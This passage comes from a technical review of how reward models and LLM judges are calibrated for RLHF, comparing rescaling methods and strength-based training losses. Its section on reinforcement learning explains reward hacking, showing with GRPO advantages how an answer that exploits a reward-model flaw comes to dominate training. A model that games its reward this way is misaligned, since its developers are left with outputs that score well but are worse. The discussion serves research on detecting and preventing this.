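Here a plays the same role as 1/T, and b shifts every prediction up or down. The shift is useful when a judge scores one answer at a time and its scores are too high. For a gap between two answers, b should normally be zero. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, a gap of 1 gives answer A an 82% chance of winning. Swapping the answers makes the gap −1 and gives answer B a 38% chance, so the two chances add up to 120% instead of 100%.

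Nandakishore mainly studied a judge called CLM, which compares numerical representations of the answers without generating text. On RewardBench 2 it picked the best of four answers 35% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, but its average confidence was about 75%. Dividing its score gaps by a single number, a T of 20.1 fitted on separate labelled items from six benchmarks, reduced its ECE from 40.2 to 6.1 points. A T this large turns 99.3% confidence in one of two answers into 56%. The corrected judge is well calibrated mainly because its confidence is now low on every item, and it still picks the same answers as before.

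A low ECE after rescaling is weak evidence that a teacher's gaps are informative because, as Agnihotri and Kapoor point out, even a model that always predicts the average success rate has an ECE of zero. Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.76 points for WildReward, but they measured it after fitting Platt scaling on half of the same benchmark. Agnihotri and Kapoor instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which also penalises a model that doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

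### Changing the spacing between scores

A single constant can't correct a teacher that exaggerates large gaps but gets small ones right. Isotonic (monotone) regression can, because it allows any curve that never goes down. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that it makes no assumption about the shape of the distortion. Suppose people agree with the teacher on 55% of labelled pairs with a gap below 1, 70% with a gap of 1 to 2, 64% with a gap of 2 to 3, and 85% with a gap above 3. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and, if they are the same size, gives both 67%.

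Merging creates new ties, since every gap between 1 and 3 now counts the same. Isotonic regression also predicts 100% agreement for the top group if people happen to agree with the teacher on every pair in it, which corresponds to an infinite reward gap. Both problems are worse with few labels. In Nandakishore's tests, isotonic regression reduced CLM's ECE on RewardBench to 1.5 points, compared with 3.2 with a single T. On JudgeBench, which has only a few hundred pairs, it left an ECE of 12.2 points, compared with 6.2 with a single T.

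Quantile matching comes from test equating, the branch of psychometrics that makes scores on different versions of an exam comparable. It replaces a judge's grade with the human grade at the same position in the distribution:

corrected grade = F_H⁻¹(F_J(grade))

F_J is the share of the judge's grades at or below a given grade, and F_H is the same share for people's grades. The correction replaces each judge grade with the human grade at the same cumulative share. Suppose a judge gives 20% of answers a 3, 40% a 4 and 40% a 5, while people give 10% of the same answers a 1, 15% a 2, 30% a 3, 30% a 4 and 15% a 5. The judge's 3 is at the 20% point, where people give a 2, so it becomes a 2. Its 4 is at the 60% point, where people also give a 4, so it stays a 4. This widens the gap between the two grades from 1 to 2. The correction can't separate two answers that the judge gave a 4.

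*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 methods on five datasets with human grades from 1 to 5, including HelpSteer2. The table gives median results for three of the methods. The last column shows how far the judge's grades would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of human grades.

| Correction | Average error, in grades | Exact matches | Distance between distributions |
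|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 42% | 0.36 |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 56% | 0.36 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 57% | 0.40 |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 55% | 0.26 |

All three methods reduced the error by more than a quarter. Quantile matching did best on the distance between distributions, but it is designed to minimise that distance, and even a judge that graded at random could match the human distribution perfectly.

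Isotonic regression made the distributions less alike because it predicts the average human grade for each of the judge's grades. The more weakly the judge's grades track human grades, the closer together these averages are, so the gaps shrink. This shrinkage is right for a single answer, since a noisy judge's high grades tend to be too high. But a student model that averages over many similar answers would remove much of the noise anyway, and the shrunken gaps would then be too small. Correcting scores for training therefore requires a different amount of shrinkage than getting the best estimate for each answer.

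The methods needed few labels. Stopping after 200 labelled examples typically gave an error only 5–6% above the lowest reached in the same run. But on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own grading instructions, no method worked well. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each task, so that real differences between tasks aren't averaged out.

### Combining judges

A developer with several judges can weight them by their record on labelled pairs. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) sets each judge's weight to roughly the log of its right answers divided by its wrong ones, with 1 added to each count. A judge that is right on 80 of 100 pairs gets a weight of log(81/21), or 1.35. One that is right on 30 gets −0.83, so its vote counts for the other answer. If the good judge votes for A and the bad one for B, the total in favour of A is 2.18, which gives a 90% probability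 that A is better.

Adding the weights assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Ten copies of the good judge would total 13.5 and give near certainty, although they provide no more information than one copy. Li therefore rescales the combined probability with a three-parameter curve fitted to labelled pairs. In theory, if the developer knows how reliable each judge is, adding a judge can never make the best possible prediction worse. This is a reason to keep weak judges if they add information that the others don't.

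The experimental results that seem to support this are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, all 38 judges together had an average log loss of 0.016 after rescaling, compared with 0.019 for the best five. Each pair on which the right answer gets a probability below 50% adds at least 0.69 to the summed loss, so an average of 0.016 means that the panel was wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs, down from 26% before rescaling. Rescaling a single score can improve accuracy that much only by moving the cut-off between the two answers. This could happen if, for example, the right answer was nearly always coded the same way, so that the rescaling curve could predict it without the judges' scores. Until someone explains these figures, they are poor evidence for keeping weak judges.

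### A calibrated judge as the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor combined several corrections and tested whether a language model learns more from the result. Their judge, built by their company FuturixAI, is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added layer that chooses between options without writing text. It answers the question "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" twice, once with the options in each order. They then average the two probabilities to cancel position bias, which requires no labels.

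They then apply Platt scaling to the averaged probability, multiplying its log-odds by 1.036 and subtracting 0.556. This changes a raw probability of 80% to 71%, and 50% to 36%. They fitted the two scaling parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, although their separate tests suggest that about 100 labels are enough.

The corrected probabilities served as the reward for training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. During training, the judge's ECE on the small model's own answers was 7.4 points. A plain judge built on the same underlying language model, with the same order averaging and Platt scaling, had an ECE of 14.1 points. These were the results on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems:

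| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Plain judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

A reward built without the correct answers worked as well as one built with them. The 1.3-point lead over the plain judge is within the noise, and each reward had only one training run, so the experiment doesn't show that halving the calibration error produces a better language model. The training method subtracts each prompt's average reward, so an error that raises all of a prompt's rewards equally has no effect. This may explain why better calibration made so little difference.

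The correction also broke down when the problems changed. On problems that the small model usually failed, the judge gave an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the answers were right. Carrying the mathematics fit over to other subjects had mixed results. The table shows the ECE in points before and after:

| Subject | Decision model, raw | With mathematics fit | Plain judge, raw | With mathematics fit |
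|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9.6 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Following instructions | 8.6 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 30.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 11.8 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Code | 16.2 | 14.2 | 21.1 | 23.3 |

A correction fitted on one kind of prompt can make a judge worse on another, as happened to the plain judge on all four subjects. Refitting the correction with 100 labels from code prompts reduced the decision model's expected calibration error (ECE) on code to 9.0 points.

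This judge estimates whether an answer is correct, which is different from preference strength. If two answers both reach the right result, the gap between their scores is close to zero even if one explanation is far clearer. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to find the better answer, the Skywork reward model had a better Brier score than the decision model (0.153 vs. 0.214) when both had 100 labels for rescaling.

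### What rescaling can't fix

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive a, isotonic regression and quantile matching never reverse the order of two scores. If a teacher scores the worse answer higher, the corrected scores will still favor that answer or, at best, be tied. In tests by Subasic and colleagues, the median rank correlation between judges and people was 0.49 both before and after correction. Even after the large reduction in its ECE, CLM was still so unreliable that a system designed to use a stronger judge whenever CLM was uncertain did so on 92% to 100% of items.

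Like a change in β, these corrections treat equal gaps the same way whatever the prompt, and a low ECE can hide the errors that remain. Suppose a teacher gives a gap of 2 to many pairs of recipes and to as many pairs of medical answers, and people agree with it 73% of the time on recipes and 88% of the time on medical answers. The best single T is 1.41, which predicts 80.5% agreement for both. The ECE over the whole dataset is then zero, although the corrected gaps are too large for every recipe pair and too small for every medical pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this dependence on the prompt as one reason why calibrating reward models remains an open problem. Another is that reinforcement learning changes the answers, so a correction fitted at the start goes out of date.

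If the labels record only which answer people prefer, even separate adjustments for recipes and medicine would fix only probability calibration. If a teacher had correctly given the spelling correction a small score gap, adjusting to such labels would widen it towards the gap for the medical correction. To correct the scale of quality itself, the developer needs labels that measure how strong the preference is.

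Correcting a score for style bias requires information about the answer as well as the score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) assumes that a reward is the sum of the true quality and a bias that depends only on one feature, such as length. It estimates the bias as the average reward of answers of similar length and subtracts it. Suppose answers of about 100 words average 1.0 and answers of about 300 words average 2.0. A 300-word answer with a reward of 2.2 drops to 0.2, while a 100-word answer with a reward of 1.6 drops to 0.6 and moves ahead. The method needs no human labels, but if longer answers are better on average because they contain more of what people asked for, it removes that advantage too.

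### Correcting scores before training

The closest 2026 examples of correcting a judge before training skip the separate reward model. Agnihotri and Kapoor use their corrected probabilities directly as rewards, and so does *SCRIBE* (2026), which trains language models to use tools. In *SCRIBE*, a judge grades each step of a task from 0 to 3. For each type of step, the researchers check how often the whole task succeeded after each grade, and they raise the reward for a 2 if tasks succeed about as often after a 2 as after a 3. The labels come from task outcomes, so they take little extra work to collect, and using a separate table for each type of step captures some of the variation that a single curve would miss. The method works only for tasks with a clear outcome.

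Neither study shows whether a reward model trained on corrected gaps is better than one trained on raw gaps. A researcher could test this by training one reward model on a teacher's raw gaps, one on gaps with a single correction for all prompts, and one on gaps with a separate correction for each kind of prompt. If the reward models are trained by regression, the single correction should make little difference once the researcher has tuned β, so any real benefit would have to come from the separate corrections.

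## Are reward models trained on strength better calibrated and more robust?

Training on strength could improve the gaps between a reward model's scores without changing its ranking accuracy, so the gaps need to be tested separately. Researchers have run few such tests. The clearest gain comes from simulations, where the true strengths are known. With real answers, most reports of better calibration don't include a comparison with a pairwise model trained on the same data, and some of the gains could come from simply rescaling the scores.

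### Two clusters in Llama 2's rewards

In Llama 2, the margin loss split the helpfulness model's rewards into a high cluster and a low one. Meta's researchers warned that such a change could affect reinforcement learning.

The split between clusters suggests poor probability calibration. The model ranked only about 63% of test pairs correctly, so if the two answers in a pair usually fall into different clusters, its predictions are confident far more often than they are correct. But Meta's plot shows rewards for single answers, not the gap between the two answers in a pair. If both answers usually fall into the same cluster, the gaps could still be modest.

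Meta standardised the rewards before reinforcement learning, which corrects rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor, but not rewards that are wrongly split into two clusters. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model gives them 0, 0.2, 2.8 and 3. After both sets are rescaled to the same average and spread, the gap between neighbouring answers should be 0.89, but it is 1.85 between the two middle answers and 0.14 between the two worst. Reinforcement learning would then give too much reward for moving an answer from the low cluster to the high one, and too little for improving it within a cluster.

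Another of Meta's tests looks more favourable. Three annotators rated each answer on a seven-point scale, and the average reward from both the helpfulness and safety models rose with the rating. The researchers concluded that their rewards were well calibrated and could measure the quality of single answers, even though the models were trained on comparisons.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose every reward is either −2 or 2, and the higher reward goes to 20% of the answers rated 2, 50% of those rated 4 and 80% of those rated 6. The average rewards are then −1.2, 0 and 1.2, which form a straight line even though no answer gets a reward in between. A rising average shows that rewards carry some information about quality across prompts, which the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee. Whether the margin helped is still unknown, because Meta didn't report the same test for a model trained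 without a margin.

### An 87% smaller error

Afsharrad and colleagues report the most striking improvement. When a model trained with the pairwise loss ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the rejected answer an average of 3.83 above the preferred one. For a model trained with ordinal regression, the average was 0.50, which is 87% lower. They conclude that the ordinal model makes its mistakes on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence, which would make it safer for reinforcement learning.

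A change of scale would produce almost the same numbers. Dividing all the pairwise model's rewards by 7.6 lowers its average error to 0.50 without changing how it ranks answers. Its largest error falls from about 20 to 2.6, close to the ordinal model's largest error of about 2.5. So the ordinal model's average and largest errors are smaller by almost the same factor, as they would be if it simply used smaller units.

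The ordinal model's rewards are on a smaller scale because its training penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small. In a separate run with this penalty, rewards on held-out pairs settled at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones. The pairwise model had no comparable penalty, so the ordinal model's smaller errors may come mostly from regularisation rather than from strength labels.

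The raw gap sizes can be read as log-odds. A gap of 3.83 in favor of the worse answer means 98% confidence in that answer, while a gap of 0.50 means 62%. But a model can have small gaps on its errors because it has small gaps on every pair. If the ordinal model also gave gaps of about 0.5 to the pairs it ranked correctly, it would be badly underconfident, because it would be right much more than 62% of the time. Checking for this requires the gaps on correctly ranked pairs as well as on errors.

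A fair comparison would use all the pairs. One option is to divide each model's average error by the standard deviation of its gaps. If that standard deviation were 7.6 for the pairwise model and 1 for the ordinal model, the average error would be half a standard deviation for both, and ordinal regression would offer no improvement. The other option is to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), ideally after fitting one scaling constant to each model on separate data.

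### Calibration scores without a matching baseline

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that ECE is easy to miscalculate for reward models, because it comes out wrong if the model's confidence is taken to be the probability it gives to the answer people chose. Suppose that in every pair 73% of people prefer one answer, and the model correctly gives that answer a 73% chance of winning. If each pair gets only one vote, the model gives the chosen answer 73% in most pairs and 27% in the rest. The chosen answer wins every time by definition, so this perfectly calibrated model appears to have an ECE of 39 points. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the order of the two answers beforehand. Among pairs where the model gives the first answer a 73% chance, the first answer should win 73% of the time.

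Label noise can also lower ECE. When *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* added noise to the labels in UltraFeedback, the resulting reward models had a lower calibration error on RewardBench. This makes sense if the models were already overconfident. Flipping 20% of the labels turns 95% agreement into 77%, so the model learns to be less confident. Noisy strength grades or soft labels could lower ECE in the same way, without teaching the model anything about strength.

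*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a large fall in expected calibration error (ECE) for the model that grades each answer from 1 to 9. The test groups the grades into three bands (bad, normal and good) and compares the model's confidence in a band with labels checked by GPT-4o and people. The last column below is calculated by assuming that all the error is overconfidence, so that average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE.

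| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, no preference training | 69.6% | 26.7 | 96.3% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6 | 91.7% |
| Trained on comparisons and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2 | 96.1% |

The largest drop in ECE, 16 points, came from training on plain comparisons, before any quality labels were used. The labels then halved the remaining ECE, but they also halved the error rate. If the last column is right, the labels made the model more confident, and its calibration improved because its accuracy rose more than its confidence. The researchers' explanation that the labels prevent overconfidence doesn't fit this pattern.

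The baseline is a general language model with no preference training, so the comparison can't show an advantage over a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. The test also ignores differences within a band. Answers scored 7.1 and 8.9 both count as good, so the model could get every gap between two good answers wrong and still have an ECE of zero.

The quality labels pushed scores to the extremes, as Meta's margins had. Experts picked 100 excellent and 100 poor answers, and the model trained with quality labels scored the excellent ones between 7 and 9 and the poor ones between 1 and 3. The researchers count this as an improvement, and it is one for such answers, but mediocre answers would have been a harder test.

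Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.8 points after Platt scaling for WildReward, the model trained on graded user feedback, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM was also trained on ratings, though from different data, so the comparison provides no evidence about the pairwise loss.

Peng and colleagues show that WildReward is more accurate when the gap between its scores is larger. On the half of the test pairs with a gap above 0.2, it was right 87% of the time. Its accuracy on all pairs was 77% or 78%, depending on model size, so it must have been right on only about 70% of the other half. A developer could send those pairs to a stronger judge. But pairwise models can also be more accurate on pairs with larger gaps, and Peng and colleagues did not run the same test on one.

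### Are the gaps the right size?

A low ECE shows only that reward gaps predict agreement. Testing whether the gaps match differences in quality requires knowing the true differences, which is possible in simulations. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices and response times for items with known values. In the noisy versions, about 8% of the choices were wrong. The researchers also gave each group of comparisons its own random response speed, as if some annotators were slower than others.

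Their method, ResponseRank, sorts the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest and puts an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. Training makes this order likely, where the chance that a comparison comes next is proportional to e^gap. With two comparisons whose gaps are 2 and 1, the correct order has a probability of

e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

Placing the zero last keeps the gaps positive, so the method learns both which answer is better and how the gaps compare. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary pairwise loss.

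Averaged over 100 runs, ResponseRank matched the pairwise model with 61% to 83% as much data. The measures included the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes, which directly tests scale calibration. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained a version on shuffled response times, which removed the strength information but kept the method the same. After comparing the two versions, they attributed the gain to the strength information rather than to a side effect of the new loss.

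The simulation provides better evidence than any of the tests on real answers, but on an easier problem. It was designed so that faster responses meant stronger preferences, and a small network learned from simple numerical attributes. Real annotators may respond slowly because an answer is long, and a method that compares only within groups can't correct for that unless the grouping accounts for length.

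Peng and colleagues came closer to testing scale on real conversations. They took 948 answers that users had followed with positive or negative feedback, from conversations held out of WildReward's training data, and measured how often a model scored a random answer with positive feedback above a random one with negative feedback. The answers came from different prompts, so a model whose scores are shifted by an arbitrary constant for each prompt should do badly. WildReward did much better than several reward models trained on comparisons.

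The test favours WildReward because the feedback came from the same source as its training data and the same language model classified both. WildReward may also have learned which prompts tend to end in complaints. If users are usually unhappy with answers about a buggy program and happy with holiday tips, a model can do well by scoring the topic and ignoring the answer. Its scores would then predict feedback across prompts, but the gaps between answers to the same prompt would be no more informative. The test also measures only order, so it can't show whether a gap of 2 represents twice as large a difference as a gap of 1.

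### What a bounded score guarantees

A regression model trained on ratings is easier to interpret than a model trained on comparisons. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note that its scores typically stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). The rewards of their best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. An answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one, so its reward meant little without the other answer's.

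Both of these models learned from strength, so the contrast between them doesn't show the effect of strength labels. The wide-ranging model started as the regression model, with scores of about 0 to 4, and then trained on comparisons weighted by strength. The researchers also amplified the effect of that last stage by moving the model's parameters 52% further in the direction they had already moved. The contrast does suggest that a model doesn't keep a good starting scale when it trains further with a loss that ignores that scale.

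A reward model can keep its scores within a range without being calibrated, for example by giving every answer a 3. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* offers a better argument for regression, which is that accurate scores limit the error in predicted preference probabilities. The logistic curve that converts the gap between two scores into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4. If the typical error in each score is 0.4 points, then on average the gap is off by at most 0.8 points and the probability by at most 20 percentage points.

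However, the proof defines the true preference probability as the logistic function of the difference in true scores, which assumes that one rating point equals one unit of log-odds. If 90% of people prefer an answer rated one point higher, a model that reproduces every rating perfectly will still predict 73%. A single scaling constant could fix this if a rating point corresponds to the same change in log-odds on every prompt.

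### Random errors are the easy ones

Afsharrad and colleagues tested robustness by corrupting the grades in HelpSteer2 and training the ordinal model on the result. They moved grades up or down by one step in one test and replaced them with random grades in the other. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. The last column shows how many labels would still favour the same answer as before after random replacement, excluding pairs that began as ties.

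| Share of grades altered | Moved by one step | Replaced at random | Labels still pointing the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 86% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 71% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 57% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-step changes "systematic shift noise" and say the learned thresholds absorb annotators' biases. Thresholds can do this in theory. If all annotators inflate their grades, so that "slightly better" becomes "better" and "better" becomes "much better", the model can lower the threshold for each grade and keep the same rewards. However, it can no longer distinguish the two grades that the inflation merged.

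But the test didn't include a bias of that kind, because each altered grade was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors largely cancelled out over similar pairs. The model predicted the original grades of validation pairs about as well at every level of this noise, so random errors in strength seem to do little harm to how well a model learns either strength or ranking.

Other methods may be just as robust. The researchers ran the noise tests only on ordinal regression, and any loss that averages over many pairs can tolerate some random errors. The results also vary a good deal by chance. Accuracy on reasoning was 80.4% with the original grades, 72.6% with 75% of the grades shifted, and 88.1% with all of them shifted.

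A teacher is most likely to pass on errors tied to features of the answer. Suppose annotators add one grade to any answer with headings and bullet points. An accurate plain answer that deserved "slightly better" than a formatted one would then be tied with it. The thresholds can't correct this because they are the same for every pair, and more data would only give the model a more precise estimate of the bonus for formatting, at about one grade.

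Results from RM-Bench suggest that strength labels offer little protection against this kind of error. In the benchmark's easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more polished style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer does. These are averages over the six combinations of base model and training data that Afsharrad and colleagues tried:

| Training | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 85% | 38% |
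| Weights | 83% | 39% |
| Soft labels | 83% | 34% |
| Ordinal regression | 84% | 39% |

All four methods scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so their models usually preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. The table has no pairwise model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether strength labels reduced the problem or made it worse.

The scores that Peng and colleagues collected for public models are inconclusive about whether training on strength helps. On the hard comparisons, the 70-billion-parameter models from INF and NVIDIA, which both used strength as a weight, scored 54% and 48%. Two smaller Skywork models trained with the pairwise loss scored 49% and 42%. WildReward scored 70% with only 8 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. If so, the source of the grades mattered more than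 the loss.

### Inheriting a judge's taste

NVIDIA's comparison with Skywork's reward model, which had learned partly from GPT-4's labels, suggests that a model can inherit preferences from whoever labelled its data. These are the full results for Chat-Hard:

| Part of Chat-Hard | Labels from | NVIDIA | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1% | 78.3% |
| LLMBar, neighbor | People | 88.8% | 89.6% |
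| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3% | 91.5% |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7% | 86.5% |

Skywork leads by 3 of the 280 pairs labelled by people and by 23 of the 176 labelled by GPT-4, a difference too large to be luck. But the two sets of pairs also differ in how their creators made the wrong answers. Skywork's GPT-4 data came from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter known biases in judges. If the OffsetBias pairs resemble the adversarial ones in LLMBar, Skywork's model could have learned to spot that kind of wrong answer, regardless of who labelled the pairs.

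The comparison is about which answer wins, not by how much. Skywork used the pairwise loss, so if its model did inherit GPT-4's preferences, it could do so from the order of the answers alone. Discarding a teacher's score gaps therefore doesn't protect a student from the teacher's biases. The comparison doesn't test whether the gaps pass on more bias than the order does.

### What happens under reinforcement learning

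Errors in gap size should do the most harm in reinforcement learning. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) explains that the difference is called the answer's advantage, and that training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

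Suppose three honest answers get rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a fourth answer exploits a flaw in the reward model. The table shows each answer's advantage if the flaw is small, so that the fourth answer gets 2.1, or large, so that it gets 6:

| Answer | Small flaw | Large flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | −1.28 | −2.25 |
| Fair | −0.28 | −1.25 |
| Good | 0.73 | −0.25 |
| Exploits the flaw | 0.83 | 3.75 |

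The order is the same in both cases. Training still encourages the good answer when the flaw is small, but when the flaw is large, it discourages every honest answer and pushes the policy towards the exploit.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows in a toy problem with a handful of possible answers that a large gap can be a sign of a flaw in the reward model rather than of high quality. The two answers that exploited the reward model had the largest advantages, and ordinary training settled on them while the true reward collapsed. A method that gave less weight to answers whose advantage could easily change sign achieved the highest true reward. The researchers built the flaw into the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often training on preference strength creates or removes such flaws.

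*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts using SimPO, a method that resembles DPO but has no reference model and, like DPO, no separate reward model. Larger margins increased over-optimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while the summaries get worse. The margin was the same for every pair, regardless of preference strength. This supports the worry that a margin can cause harm simply by requiring a wide gap between the two responses' scores, though a larger model or a separate reward model might behave differently.

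Llama 2 used strength-based margins, but it provides little evidence about whether they cause harm. Its first four versions used the reward model only to pick the best of several answers, which depends on the order of the rewards and not their size. Meta then added reinforcement learning, which does use their size. To check for exploitation of the reward model, the researchers compared its rewards with those of a second reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence. They suggested that their repeated updates to the models might be helping to prevent it. They didn't train a chatbot on a reward model without margins for comparison.

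The most encouraging result is from NVIDIA, where Wang and colleagues used their strength-weighted reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE. The REINFORCE model reached higher rewards and also scored far higher with outside judges, getting 85.0 on Arena Hard compared with 58.6 for the PPO model and 55.7 for the original. If the reward model had serious flaws that were easy to exploit, pushing its rewards higher should have hurt these scores. The answers got 27% longer, but the REINFORCE model also did well on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length.

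Wang and colleagues also ran PPO with an older reward model, trained by regression on ratings. The resulting chatbot scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, lower than before PPO, so bounded rewards don't guarantee good results. The older reward model was also built on an earlier version of Llama and ranked answers less accurately, and PPO with the newer one included a second round of training. Both reward models used strength in some form, and the comparison again had no pairwise control.

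Peng and colleagues found that training a chatbot with WildReward raised its Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 63.5, compared with 57.7 for ArmoRM. But they used online DPO, which used the reward model's scores only to pick the best and worst of eight answers. A reward model that ranked the answers in the same order, but with very wrong gaps between their scores, would have produced the same chatbot. Thies and colleagues found in their tests that more accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated, but they leave the effects of poor calibration on later training to future work.

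### Separating strength from its side effects

A strength-based loss changes several things at once. It adds information, but it can also limit or widen the gaps, give some pairs more influence, and cost money that could have bought more comparisons. An experiment could separate these effects by training five reward models on the same pairs, with the same labels for which answer is better:

| Reward model | What it controls for |
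|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | The starting point |
| Pairwise loss with a penalty on large gaps | Regularisation |
| Pairwise loss with extra comparisons of equal cost | More data |
| Strength-based loss with shuffled strengths | Side effects of the loss |
| Strength-based loss with true strengths | – |

Shuffling would move strengths between pairs without changing which answer is better. The average margin or weight would stay the same, but individual margins or weights would no longer show which preferences are strong. If the model trained on shuffled strengths did as well as the one trained on true strengths, the benefit would come from the loss itself. If both beat the plain pairwise model but not the pairwise model with a penalty, the benefit would come from regularisation.

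Each model would need several training runs because results vary so much by chance. Before comparing reward gaps, the researchers should divide each model's gaps by a constant fitted to separate pairs, so that no model scores better just because its rewards are in smaller units. They could measure probability calibration on pairs with about 20 votes each. For scale calibration, they could ask people which of two improvements on different prompts matters more, and check how often the reward model gives that improvement the larger gap.

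The last step would be to train a chatbot on each reward model with GRPO or a similar method, and have people compare the chatbots after they have moved equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, a reward model with larger gaps between its scores would move its chatbot further.

Another version of the experiment could test for inherited errors. The researchers could increase the strength of every preference for a longer answer and leave the direction labels unchanged. If the resulting chatbot wrote longer answers than one trained on the true strengths, it could only have learned this from the altered strengths.
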